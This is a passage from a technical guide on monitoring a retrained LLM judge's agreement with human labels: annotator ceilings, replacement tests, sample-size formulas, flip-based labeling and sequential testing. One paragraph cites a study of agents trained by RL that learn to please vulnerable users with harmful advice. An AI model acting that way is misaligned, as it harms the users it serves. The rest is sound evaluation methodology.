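Small overlaps make the ceiling very uncertain. Au and Noronha had two human labels for only 30 items, and the annotators agreed on 21 of them (70%). This gives a ceiling of about 82%, but the true rate of human agreement could plausibly be between 52% and 83%, which puts the ceiling between 60% and 91%. The two agreement rates in the table, 77.6% between a person and the judge and 70% between the two people, also come from different numbers of items. On the 30 shared items, kappa was 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the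 judge and 0.395 between the two people, a much smaller advantage for the judge than the table's rates suggest.

### Comparing the judge with an individual annotator

A fair comparison scores the judge and a person against the same labels. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the judge matched the majority of the four annotators on 67.9% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed on 57.6%. Most of that gap could arise because the majority label is less noisy than a single annotator's label. The judge agreed with individual annotators only slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

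The simplest fair method is to leave out each annotator in turn and score both that annotator and the judge against the others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) does this in a study of agents that learn to please vulnerable users with harmful advice. Its three authors rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's rank correlation with the remaining raters averaged 0.831, compared with 0.822 for the left-out rater, but its Krippendorff's alpha was slightly lower (0.786 against 0.807). The judge ordered the responses as well as people did but rated many of them as less harmful.

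However, that judge only evaluated the agents. The rewards came from a smaller model, which Eshuijs and colleagues checked only against another language model, and the two agreed poorly. Re-scoring should test the judge that supplies the rewards.

Another method is to replace one annotator with the judge and see whether agreement within the group changes. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tried this with five people who had rated explanations of answers to commonsense questions. When a larger model replaced one of them, agreement usually stayed the same or rose. But the best model's correlation with the majority labels averaged only 0.72, ranging from 0.54 to 0.93 depending on what was being rated.

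These results are compatible because a replacement test is fairly insensitive to a judge's errors. When a judge replaces one of three annotators, one of the three pairs still consists of two people. At a label reliability of 0.85, a judge that is right only 75% of the time would lower the average agreement between pairs from 74.5% to just under 70%. With five annotators, six of the ten pairs would be unaffected, and the drop would be smaller.

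Brassard and colleagues also found that adding another person to a small group brought its majority vote closer to the original labels than adding a model did. But the original labels were the majority vote of all five people, including the one added, which gave the person an advantage over the model.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether replacing a human annotator with the judge increases disagreement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one label with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The judge passes if the data rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement (1 − alpha) of 10% or more. If alpha among people is 0.60, for example, the data must rule out a drop of 0.04 or more.

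Across 20 datasets, judges with a standard reasoning prompt passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 49 of those 71, including the judge raised agreement. On one dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test works less well when people barely agree, because it then permits a large loss. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass when alpha among people was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

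The alternative annotator test, an earlier method, compares the judge with each person separately. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe it in these steps:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the judge matches, and how many the left-out annotator matches.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
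4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the lower cost of the judge.
5. Repeat for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a margin of 0.2, a judge can pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Suppose it does better than the left-out annotator on 15% of items, worse on 25%, and equally well on the rest. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 75% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. This 10-point gap is within the margin, and 200 items would be enough for the judge to pass if it did this well against each of three annotators.

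A small set can give the opposite result. On 120 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. But GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts. The majority label was again easier to match than a single expert's label, and each expert had labeled only about 82 of the pairs, which made it hard to show that GPT-4o was within the margin.

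Han and colleagues use a z-score instead:

z = (judge's average kappa with the people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

A judge's z is the number of standard deviations between its kappa and the mean kappa of the human pairs. The judge counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if it is higher. With three annotators, the standard deviation comes from only three pairs. If the pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a judge with 0.82 has a z of 1.2 and is super-consistent. If they have 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the same judge has a z of 0.2 and is human-like. Adding items doesn't fix this, because the standard deviation measures how much the pairs differ, not how uncertain the judge's kappa is.

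The average for people also varied with the judge being compared. As a result, one model with a kappa of 0.804 counted as super-consistent and another with 0.806 as human-like. Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent judges may be either more reliable than people or too simplistic. The differences are so small that the category probably shouldn't influence the choice of a judge.

Leaving out one annotator seems the most useful of these methods for re-scoring, because it gives comparable figures for the judge and for people at every iteration. The pass/fail tests are better suited to deciding whether to use a judge than to tracking it, since a judge that barely passed at one iteration and barely failed at the next may not have changed.

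### One judge against two panels

All of these comparisons depend on who the annotators are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. Both panels had rated the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The summaries came from SummEval, a public dataset in which 16 systems each summarized 100 news articles. The table gives the judge's correlation with each panel's average ratings, along with two human comparisons.

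| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge would seem reasonably good if compared only with the expert ratings, but useless if compared only with the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others, so their ratings were not random. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's failure to predict them was not due to weakness. When Narayanan tested six judges from the same family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers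 never exceeded 0.053.

Correcting for annotator noise doesn't close the gap between the judge's correlations with the two panels. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, which gives ceilings of 0.89 and 0.91. Dividing by these ceilings raises the judge's correlation to 0.64 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowdworkers. Both panels would pass a reliability check, and the crowdworkers would score slightly higher. Reliability measures whether the people in a panel agree with each other, but they may agree about something other than what the developers want to measure.

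Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depended on which system had written the summary. For the experts this was 18% to 34%, depending on which quality they were rating. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, no more than chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They were apparently reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

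It's unclear why the panels differed so much. Neither the length of the summaries nor a tendency of crowdworkers to give a summary similar scores on every quality explains it. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. This probably made their ratings more consistent and may have changed what they paid attention to. The result comes from a single dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template, so we don't know how common such gaps are. Narayanan examined 13 public resources for testing judges and found only this one suitable for the comparison. Many of the others have a single pool of annotators or have merged their labels.

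The experts aren't necessarily right either. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work, since these had passed a screening and rated consistently. The better reference panel depends on whose judgment the agent is supposed to satisfy.

The mix of annotators on a panel also affects which judges pass. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed the team's replacement test, but judges that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If an agent has to serve both groups, developers can run the test separately for each, provided every item has at least three labels from each group.

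An agent's versions correspond to the systems in SummEval, and its tasks correspond to the articles. If a panel's ratings vary between tasks but not between attempts at the same task, they can't show whether the judge rewards the better attempts. Developers can check for this problem before training by having the panel rate several attempts of clearly different quality at each task.

The team should keep the same panel, instructions and procedure for labeling fresh items during training, because a change in any of these could look like a sudden failure of the judge. If the team has to replace the annotators, both panels should label a shared batch first. Agreement between the panels shows whether the old ceiling and agreement rates are still comparable with the new ones.

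## How many labels it takes to detect a drop

The number of labels determines how precisely a team knows the judge's agreement rate. If the true rate is p and people have labeled n independent items, the measured rate falls within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When agreement is near 80%, 246 labels give a margin of plus or minus 5 points, and 683 give plus or minus 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, and a margin of 1 point would take about 6,150. At 90% agreement, 139 labels are enough for a margin of 5 points.

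These margins apply to a single iteration and are a poor guide to whether agreement has fallen between two. The margin for a change between iterations depends heavily on whether both were scored on the same items.

### New items or the same items again

To plan a comparison, developers first choose a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a change when agreement has stayed the same. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real drop of a stated size. The formulas use the matching values of the normal distribution, z_α/2 = 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z_β = 0.84 for 80% power.

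Suppose people label a new set of n items at each of the two iterations. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, where δ is the difference, each set needs

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 labels per set.

If the judge scores the same items both times, most of them tell us nothing about the change, because the judge matched the label in both rounds or in neither. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the b items that the judge used to match and no longer does (losses) and the c items that it now matches for the first time (gains). If the judge has not become better or worse, each of these items is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

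χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and the change is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. For the fall from 264 to 255 matches discussed earlier, nine losses and no gains give 81/9 = 9, and a p-value of about 0.003. With 39 losses and 30 gains, the statistic is 81/69 = 1.2 and the p-value about 0.28. When only a few items change, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For nine losses in a row it is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%.

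The number of items needed now depends on ψ, the share of items whose match status changes in either direction:

n = (z_α/2 × √ψ + z_β × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

When ψ is 10%, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 310 labels in total instead of 2,180, because both rounds use the same labels. The table gives the figures for smaller and larger falls.

| Fall in agreement | Different items, labels per set | Same items, ψ = 5% | Same items, ψ = 10% | Same items, ψ = 20% |
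|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 78% | 6,507 | 979 | 1,960 | 3,923 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,091 | 155 | 312 | 626 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 | Impossible | 77 | 155 |

(Agreement can't fall by ten points if only 5% of items change.)

Developers who already have a gold set can solve the formulas for its minimum detectable drop. This is 5.1 points for 300 fixed items with ψ at 10%, and 9.8 points for two different sets of 300.

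Small sets can also make a drop look larger than it is. With 100 fixed items and ψ at 10%, a real five-point fall would be significant only about 35% of the time. In most of those cases the measured fall would be six points or more, so a developer who reacted only to significant results would usually overestimate the damage. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this exaggeration. In its survey of human evaluations at a 2019 conference on language processing, 69% had used 100 items or fewer.

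They also recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for designs too complicated for a formula. Developers invent a population with the drop they want to detect, draw a gold set from it, run the planned test, and repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the test finds a significant drop.

### How much pairing saves in practice

The advantage of using the same items depends on how similar the two sets of results are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this advantage using question-by-question results from five language models on four public tests, which gave 40 comparisons between models. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. The ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75 for the middle half of the comparisons, and the largest was 5.39.

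The ratio is close to 1 / (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers. In the example of a fall from 80% to 75% with ψ at 10%, the correlation is 0.72 and the ratio is 3.5. Two versions of one judge are probably more alike than two separately trained models, so re-scoring may well save more than Kotawala's median. The saving would be smaller if the judge had changed a lot.

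Kotawala also checked that the paired formula achieves its target power. For three of the comparisons, Kotawala drew 1,000 samples of the recommended size, and 80% to 83% of them gave a significant result.

Adapting a formula for separate samples by multiplying its answer by 1 − r gives half the correct number if the formula allows for the random error of only one of the two models. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

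### The flip rate limits the drop

If a judge has only two possible verdicts, developers can find the ψ they need for the paired formula without labels. When a verdict changes from "success" to "failure", the judge loses a match if the label is "success" and gains one if the label is "failure". An item's match status therefore changes exactly when its verdict flips, so ψ is the share of fixed items on which the verdict has flipped. Developers can compute it from the log as soon as the new judge has run.

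The flip rate also limits how much agreement can have changed. If 6 of 300 verdicts flip, agreement on those items has changed by at most two points, and it changes by the full two points only if the flips were all losses or all gains. This limit holds even if some labels are wrong.

The limit for the judge's outputs in general is a little higher, because another sample might have contained more flips. With 6 flips among 300 items, the true flip rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Unlabeled items are easy to collect, and with 60 flips among 3,000 items, the upper limit would fall to about 2.5%.

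*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves this limit for updates to any model whose errors depend only on its output and the correct label. The proof does not cover cases where a language model decides what counts as an error. Re-scoring is not such a case, because the judge is the model under test and people supply the labels.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, reach the same result. They score each question +1 if only the new version of a model answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. When both versions give the same final answer, the score must be 0, so that question needs no label. The average score therefore can't be further from 0 than the share of questions with different answers. Developers can accept the update without any labels if that share is no larger than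 the change they will tolerate.

Zhou and colleagues' setting differs from re-scoring in that the two versions can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, so some changed answers don't affect accuracy. The same can happen with a judge that is allowed to call ties. Its flip rate is then an upper limit on ψ rather than equal to it, and agreement still can't change by more than the flip rate.

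Although a low flip rate is reassuring, a high one is not evidence of harm. In Balachandran's experiments, one way of compressing a classifier typically changed 15% of its predictions and lowered its accuracy by 14 points. Some retrained language models disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of inputs, partly because retraining is somewhat random.

An unchanged judge also flips some verdicts when it is rerun, 6% to 9% in Sun and colleagues' test. For a judge that inconsistent, a flip rate from single runs will rarely rule out a five-point drop. Developers should compare the flip rate between iterations with the rate between two runs of the same judge. If the two rates are about equal, there is little sign that the judge has changed.

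### Labeling only the flips

When the flip rate is too high to rule out a drop, people need to label only the flipped items. Suppose a team has saved 2,000 unlabeled attempts, and the retrained judge gives a different verdict on 100 of them. Agreement has changed by at most five points. People label those 100 and find that the new verdict is right on 40 and wrong on 60. The net loss is 20 matches out of 2,000, or one point, with a standard error of half a point. Labeling the other 1,900 attempts would not have changed this estimate, because the judge's verdicts on them stayed the same.

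In the table above, detecting a two-point fall with ψ at 10% therefore takes 1,960 items but only about 196 labels. That is fewer than the 312 labels needed to detect a five-point fall when every item is labeled.

If there are too many flips to label, the team can label a random sample of them. Each labeled flip is either a gain or a loss, so with m labels the standard error of the change is at most about ψ / √m, as long as the pool of unlabeled items is large. With a flip rate ψ of 10%, estimating the change to within two points takes (1.96 × 0.10 / 0.02)², or about 96 labeled flips. Labeling randomly chosen items would take about 960 labels, because nine out of ten would fall on items that had not flipped. Balachandran proves that, in general, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the flip rate when people label only flips, and in proportion to the flip rate when they label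 at random. No method can improve on labeling only flips by more than a modest factor.

In Balachandran's tests, the method had to confirm that harmless updates lowered accuracy by less than one point. In 56% of 1,672 cases, the models disagreed so rarely that the method needed no labels. In the 163 cases where they disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labeling. Most of these updates were small changes to simple classifiers, and a retrained judge is likely to change its verdicts more often.

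In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the number of labels needed depended heavily on how often the two versions gave identical answers. The simulations tested whether an update had changed accuracy by more than five points, using pools of 3,000 questions. When the two versions gave the same answer to 85% of the questions, the method needed an average of 23 to 159 labels per decision. When every answer was worded differently, as can happen with free text, it needed an average of 128 to 1,535. A pass/fail judge fits the first case because its old and new versions give the same verdict on most items.

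Their method also uses a second language model to predict each outcome, and these predictions help decide what to label next. A common rule is to label the cases where the second model's confidence is low and mostly skip those where it is high. That rule did badly when labeling could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. In one set of simulations, the number of labels needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the second model's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%. A high-confidence prediction can still be badly wrong, so a method that rarely checks such predictions has to allow for large errors among them. Developers who use a second model to choose which flips to label should therefore still label a fair number of those it predicts with high confidence.

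Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) applied the same idea to real medical data in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*. They updated a model that detects irregular heart rhythms and ran the old and new versions on 4,302 recordings. Experts labeled only the 307 recordings on which the versions disagreed, 93% fewer than the full set.

However, labels on flips measure only the change. To estimate how good the new model was, Musgrove and colleagues had to assume that the old one still recognized 72.7% of healthy recordings, as in an earlier study. This gave an estimate of 87.5% for the new model, close to the 88.9% they found on a second, fully labeled set. But the old model scored 81.4% on that set, so the assumption could easily have been off by several points. To measure the judge's agreement rate as well as the change in it, a team should also label a random sample.

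Labeling only the flips is also not enough for some metrics. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with F1, a score that combines how many of the real positives a classifier finds with how many of its positive predictions are right. Two classifiers disagree on three of ten items, and people label those three. Depending on the labels of the other seven, the first classifier may score 0.20 against the second's 0, or 0.80 against 0.86, even if we know that exactly four of the ten items are positive. For a judge, labeled flips give the change in the number of failures it passes, but developers also need the total number of failures among the items to calculate the change in the false-positive rate.

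### Noisy labels and repeated judgments

The figures so far assume that the labels are right. With a label reliability q of 0.85, a five-point fall in accuracy appears as only a 3.5-point fall in agreement with the labels, because the difference is multiplied by 2q − 1. The flip rate ψ doesn't depend on the labels and stays at 10%, so detecting the drop takes about 640 items instead of 310.

Adding items would help more than adding labels to each item. If three people labeled each item and the majority decided, the team would need about 405 items, but 1,215 labels instead of 640.

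Averaging repeated judgments is a cheaper way to gain power. Miller gives a sample-size formula for this case. With K judgments per item in each round, it is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (V_change + V_old / K + V_new / K) / δ²

V_change is the variance across items of the real change in the judge's chance of matching the label. V_old and V_new are the variances that the old and new judge's randomness adds to a single verdict. For the judge in the earlier example, whose verdicts differ between runs on 8.4% of items, V_old and V_new are both about 0.042. If ψ is 10% in single runs and agreement falls by five points, V_change is about 0.0135. Detecting the drop then takes about 306 items with one judgment per item, 130 with three, and 95 with five.

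The saving is this large only because most of the flips in the example are random. If the judge never changed its verdict on a rerun, repeated judgments would save nothing. Repeated judgments also change the flip limit, since an item can go from passing in five runs out of five to passing in four. The change in agreement is then at most the average absolute change in the items' pass rates. This corresponds to an extension that Balachandran proves for continuous scores.

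### Several attempts at one task, and subgroups

A retrained judge that starts to misread one website may lose matches on every attempt at that site's tasks. To allow for such grouping, the usual correction multiplies the number of items by the design effect

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of attempts per task. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how similar the changes are within a task, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With five attempts per task and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and 312 items become about 560. Wang and colleagues' 931 phone attempts at 289 tasks would, with the same ICC, be worth about 645 independent ones.

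The ICC here measures how similar changes in match status are within a task, so it can be close to zero even when the agreement rate varies a lot between tasks.

Large groups can raise the number of labels needed even when the ICC is small. Kotawala compared models that were adjacent in a ranking, using their answers to 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. The median ICC was 0.001, which nearly doubled the required number of questions. For one pair of models, whose gap was concentrated in certain subjects, the ICC was 0.036 and the requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621. Correcting for the ICC increased the number of comparisons with too few questions from four of nine to six. These estimates are rough because there were only 14 subjects, but a gold set made up of a few websites with many attempts each would have the same problem.

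After a round, developers can calculate a standard error that allows for grouping directly from the log. They count each loss as −1, each gain as +1 and every other item as 0. If S is the sum for a task, m its number of items and d the average over all n items, then

standard error of the change = √(sum over tasks of (S − m × d)²) / n

This is the version of Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

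Detecting a drop within subgroups takes far more items than detecting one in the overall average. If a fifth of a 300-item set consists of shopping tasks, the smallest drop the team could detect with those 60 items is about 12.5 points, and only if the judge gains no new matches among them. A drop of that size would lower the overall rate by 2.5 points, which the team would probably miss using the full set. To detect a five-point drop in each of four kinds of task, with ψ at 10%, the team would need 312 items of each kind. Testing four groups also creates four chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% significance level among them to compensate raises the requirement to about 443 items each.

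Flip rates reduce the number of labels this takes, because developers can compute them for each subgroup without labels and then label the flips in the subgroups with the highest rates. Balachandran tested simultaneous checks of this kind on eight subgroups. The checks detected 89% of the subgroups that an update had made worse, with only three false alarms across 72 model comparisons.

### Combining human labels with model ratings

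Fresh items don't allow a paired comparison with the first iteration, so the 1,090 labels per set remain a serious obstacle. One way to reduce them is a two-stage design, which, like prediction-powered inference, combines a model's ratings of every item with human labels on a random sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels this takes. Let n* be the number that would be enough without the model, N the number of items the model rates, and R² the share of the variance in human labels that its ratings explain. The number of human labels needed is then

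n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

This is the formula for the effective number of labels that Arawjo uses, solved for n. In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 human labels and R² is 0.70. People have to label 65 of the items if the model rates 2,000, or about 92 if it rates only 400. The number of human labels never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the model rates.

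The team can save a little more by labeling a larger share of the items that the model rates less accurately. In another of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best split is 94 labels, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Labeling the same share of both halves would take about 101 labels, or about seven more.

Kim's formula is for averages of human ratings, such as the agent's success rate. To apply it to an agreement rate, developers need a model that predicts whether the judge will match the human label. The judge itself is of little use, since it would have to predict which of its own verdicts are wrong. A second model could make the prediction, but R² would probably be much lower than 0.70, especially if both models make the same mistakes. With an R² of 0.4 and 5,000 rated items, the number of labels needed would fall from 1,090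 to about 720. With an R² of 0.1, it would fall only to about 1,000.

R² also has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates it, the team will collect too few labels and the estimate will be less precise than planned.

### A budget for ten iterations

Suppose a team retrains its judge after each of ten iterations and wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% since the start. The judge scores recorded attempts by a computer-using agent, each at a different task, and about 10% of verdicts flip between the first judge and any later one. Labeling takes 47 minutes per attempt, as it did for Sun and colleagues' annotators. That time covers three labels and a review, so for this budget we treat the final labels as correct. Each judge call costs 1.3 cents, as it did for Yang and colleagues.

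| Plan | Attempts labeled | Hours of labeling | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of 312, scored at the start and after every iteration | 312 | 244 | 3,432 ($45) |
| A fresh set of 1,091 at the start and after every iteration | 12,001 | 9,400 | 12,001 ($156) |
| The fixed set, plus 300 fresh attempts at iterations 5 and 10 | 912 | 714 | 4,032 ($52) |

Labeling fresh sets at every iteration takes more than 9,000 hours, which is more than most teams can manage. The fixed set takes about a fortieth of that time but covers only old outputs, so some version of the third plan is the realistic choice. Its weakness is that comparing a fresh set of 300 with the original 312 can reliably detect only a fall of nearly ten points or more. A team that needs to detect a five-point fall on current outputs would do better to label one large fresh set near the end of training than several small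 ones along the way.

The fixed set would need even less labeling if the team labeled only the flips. At the first comparison, about 31 of the 312 attempts would need labels, which takes 24 hours. Each label describes the attempt itself, so the team can reuse it whenever that attempt flips again. Over ten iterations, the team would label at most 312 attempts, and probably far fewer if the same borderline cases keep flipping. Alternatively, it could use the time saved to work with a larger unlabeled pool and detect smaller drops.

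The team can use the same shortcut on fresh items to test whether the retrained judge is better than the old one on the current agent's outputs. It runs both judges on a few thousand new attempts and labels only those where the judges disagree. The team can't use the shortcut to test whether a frozen judge has become less accurate as the agent changed, because the same judge scores different attempts, which leaves no disagreements to label.

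Each comparison in this budget has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and correcting for ten comparisons would raise all the label counts. Comparing each judge with the first one is also safer than comparing it with the one before it. Ten successive drops of one point would each be too small for these sets to detect, but together they would lower agreement from 80% to 70%.

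## Testing after every iteration without false alarms

Suppose a team tests its judge at the 5% level after each of twenty iterations, and the judge never gets better or worse. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false alarms would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. The team would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and might discard a good judge because of it.

Tests on a fixed gold set are not independent, because they all use the same items and compare each new judge with the same first one. If the first judge happened to do unusually well on these items, every later judge will look worse, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs. The share of runs with at least one false alarm is therefore below 64%, but usually still well above 5%.

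How far below depends on how the judge changes. If the team retrains it from the same starting point each time, the new judges may all differ from the first by a similar number of randomly flipped verdicts, and any two comparisons then have a correlation of about 0.5. If each update builds on the last and flips a few more verdicts at random, the net change is a running total, like the result of a medical trial as more patients enroll. The last column shows the false-alarm rates for that case, taken from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

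| Tests at the 5% level | Independent tests | Shared baseline, correlation 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 25% |

For a running total, the rate reaches 53% after 1,000 tests, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is certain.

### Many comparisons on one fixed set

Re-scoring a fixed set adds no new human judgments, so testing after every iteration means making many comparisons on one sample. The simplest way to control false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each has to reach the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the tests are correlated.

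The correction makes real drops harder to detect. In the earlier example, where 10% of verdicts flip and the team wants to detect a five-point drop, the number of labels needed rises from 312 to about 595.

Dunnett's test, designed to compare several treatments with one control group, accounts for the correlation. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* extends it to treatments that join a trial partway through, much as new judges appear during training. Dunnett's test saves few labels here, since the team would still need about 560 with a correlation of 0.5. Testing only every fifth iteration, for four tests in total, reduces the number to about 443, but a drop could go unnoticed for four iterations.

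A team can also keep testing at the 5% level and confirm each alarm on a second set of items. If the judge is no worse, both sets will show a significant change only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), so the chance of a confirmed false alarm in twenty iterations is at most 5%. Each set needs about 420 items for an 80% chance that a five-point drop shows up on both, but people have to label only the flips in the second set, about 42 items, and only after an alarm. This seems the best option for most teams because it postpones much of the labeling until it is needed.

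None of these corrections protects a team that revises the judge in response to the results, a risk that the next section takes up.

### Fresh labels and evidence as a bet

Fresh items bring new human judgments at every labeled iteration, so evidence about the judge accumulates. Medical researchers have long had methods for checking accumulating data. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares several for a trial with five evenly spaced analyses. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each analysis, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires very strong evidence early and a p-value below about 0.04 at the end. Later versions allow the timing to vary, but they still measure progress against a planned total amount of data, and a training run often has no planned end.

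*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that stay valid however often researchers check their results and whenever they stop. It mentions a well-known psychology study on "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because the team had checked the results after every small batch of participants.

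Their methods measure evidence as winnings in a game. Suppose a team requires its judge to match people on at least 80% of fresh items. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the judge meets this requirement. After each labeled item,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (0.80 − y))

where y is 1 if the judge matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the team sets before seeing the label. With λ at 0.625, a match multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a mismatch multiplies it by 1.5. If the judge is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the game is fair. If the judge is better than that, the team loses money on average.

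A player in a fair game who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Otherwise, a player who stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average. This rule, called Ville's inequality, lets the team check its wealth after every item for as long as it likes and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process.

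Here is an invented run in which people label 50 fresh items every fifth iteration:

| Iteration | Matches out of 50 | Wealth afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | $0.16 |
| 10 | 39 | $0.08 |
| 15 | 35 | $0.31 |
| 20 | 33 | $3.75 |
| 25 | 34 | $26 |

The judge gets worse after iteration 10, and the alarm comes at iteration 25.

The agent may change during the test, because the bet is fair or unfavorable whenever the judge's current agreement is 80% or higher. The size of the bet affects only how quickly the wealth grows. The bet above grows it fastest if agreement has fallen to 70%, and turning $1 into $20 then takes about 106 items on average. A team that doesn't know how large a drop to expect can divide its dollar among several bets.

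One weakness is that good early results use up the money. By iteration 10 the team had eight cents left and had to win back its losses first. The team could instead top its money up to $1 whenever it would start a batch with less. In this run it would then have reached $49 at iteration 20, one batch sooner. Topping up changes the guarantee, however, to one where false alarms will eventually happen, but on average at least 20 batches apart.

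### Confidence sequences and what they cost

The same game can produce an interval for the agreement rate. The team bets against every possible rate at once and keeps the rates against which it has won less than $20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one sample size chosen in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, develop efficient versions for any quantity with known limits, such as a score from 0 to 10.

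For matches and mismatches, one version is easy to compute. If the judge has matched m of n labels, keep every rate p for which

(n + 1) × probability of exactly m matches in n items at rate p > 0.05

| Matches | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 250 | 75.0% to 85.0% | 70.6% to 87.6% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 75.2% to 84.3% |

The confidence sequence is almost twice as wide because it has to remain valid whenever it is checked. It also assumes that the rate stays constant while the labels come in, so it is suited to deciding when to stop labeling the outputs of one version of the agent, but not to pooling labels from many versions.

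Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, reduce the number of human labels by choosing which items people see. Several cheap models first score every item. The method uses these scores and the labels so far to predict whether the judge will match the human label, and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It sends uncertain items to people more often, but every item has some chance of being selected.

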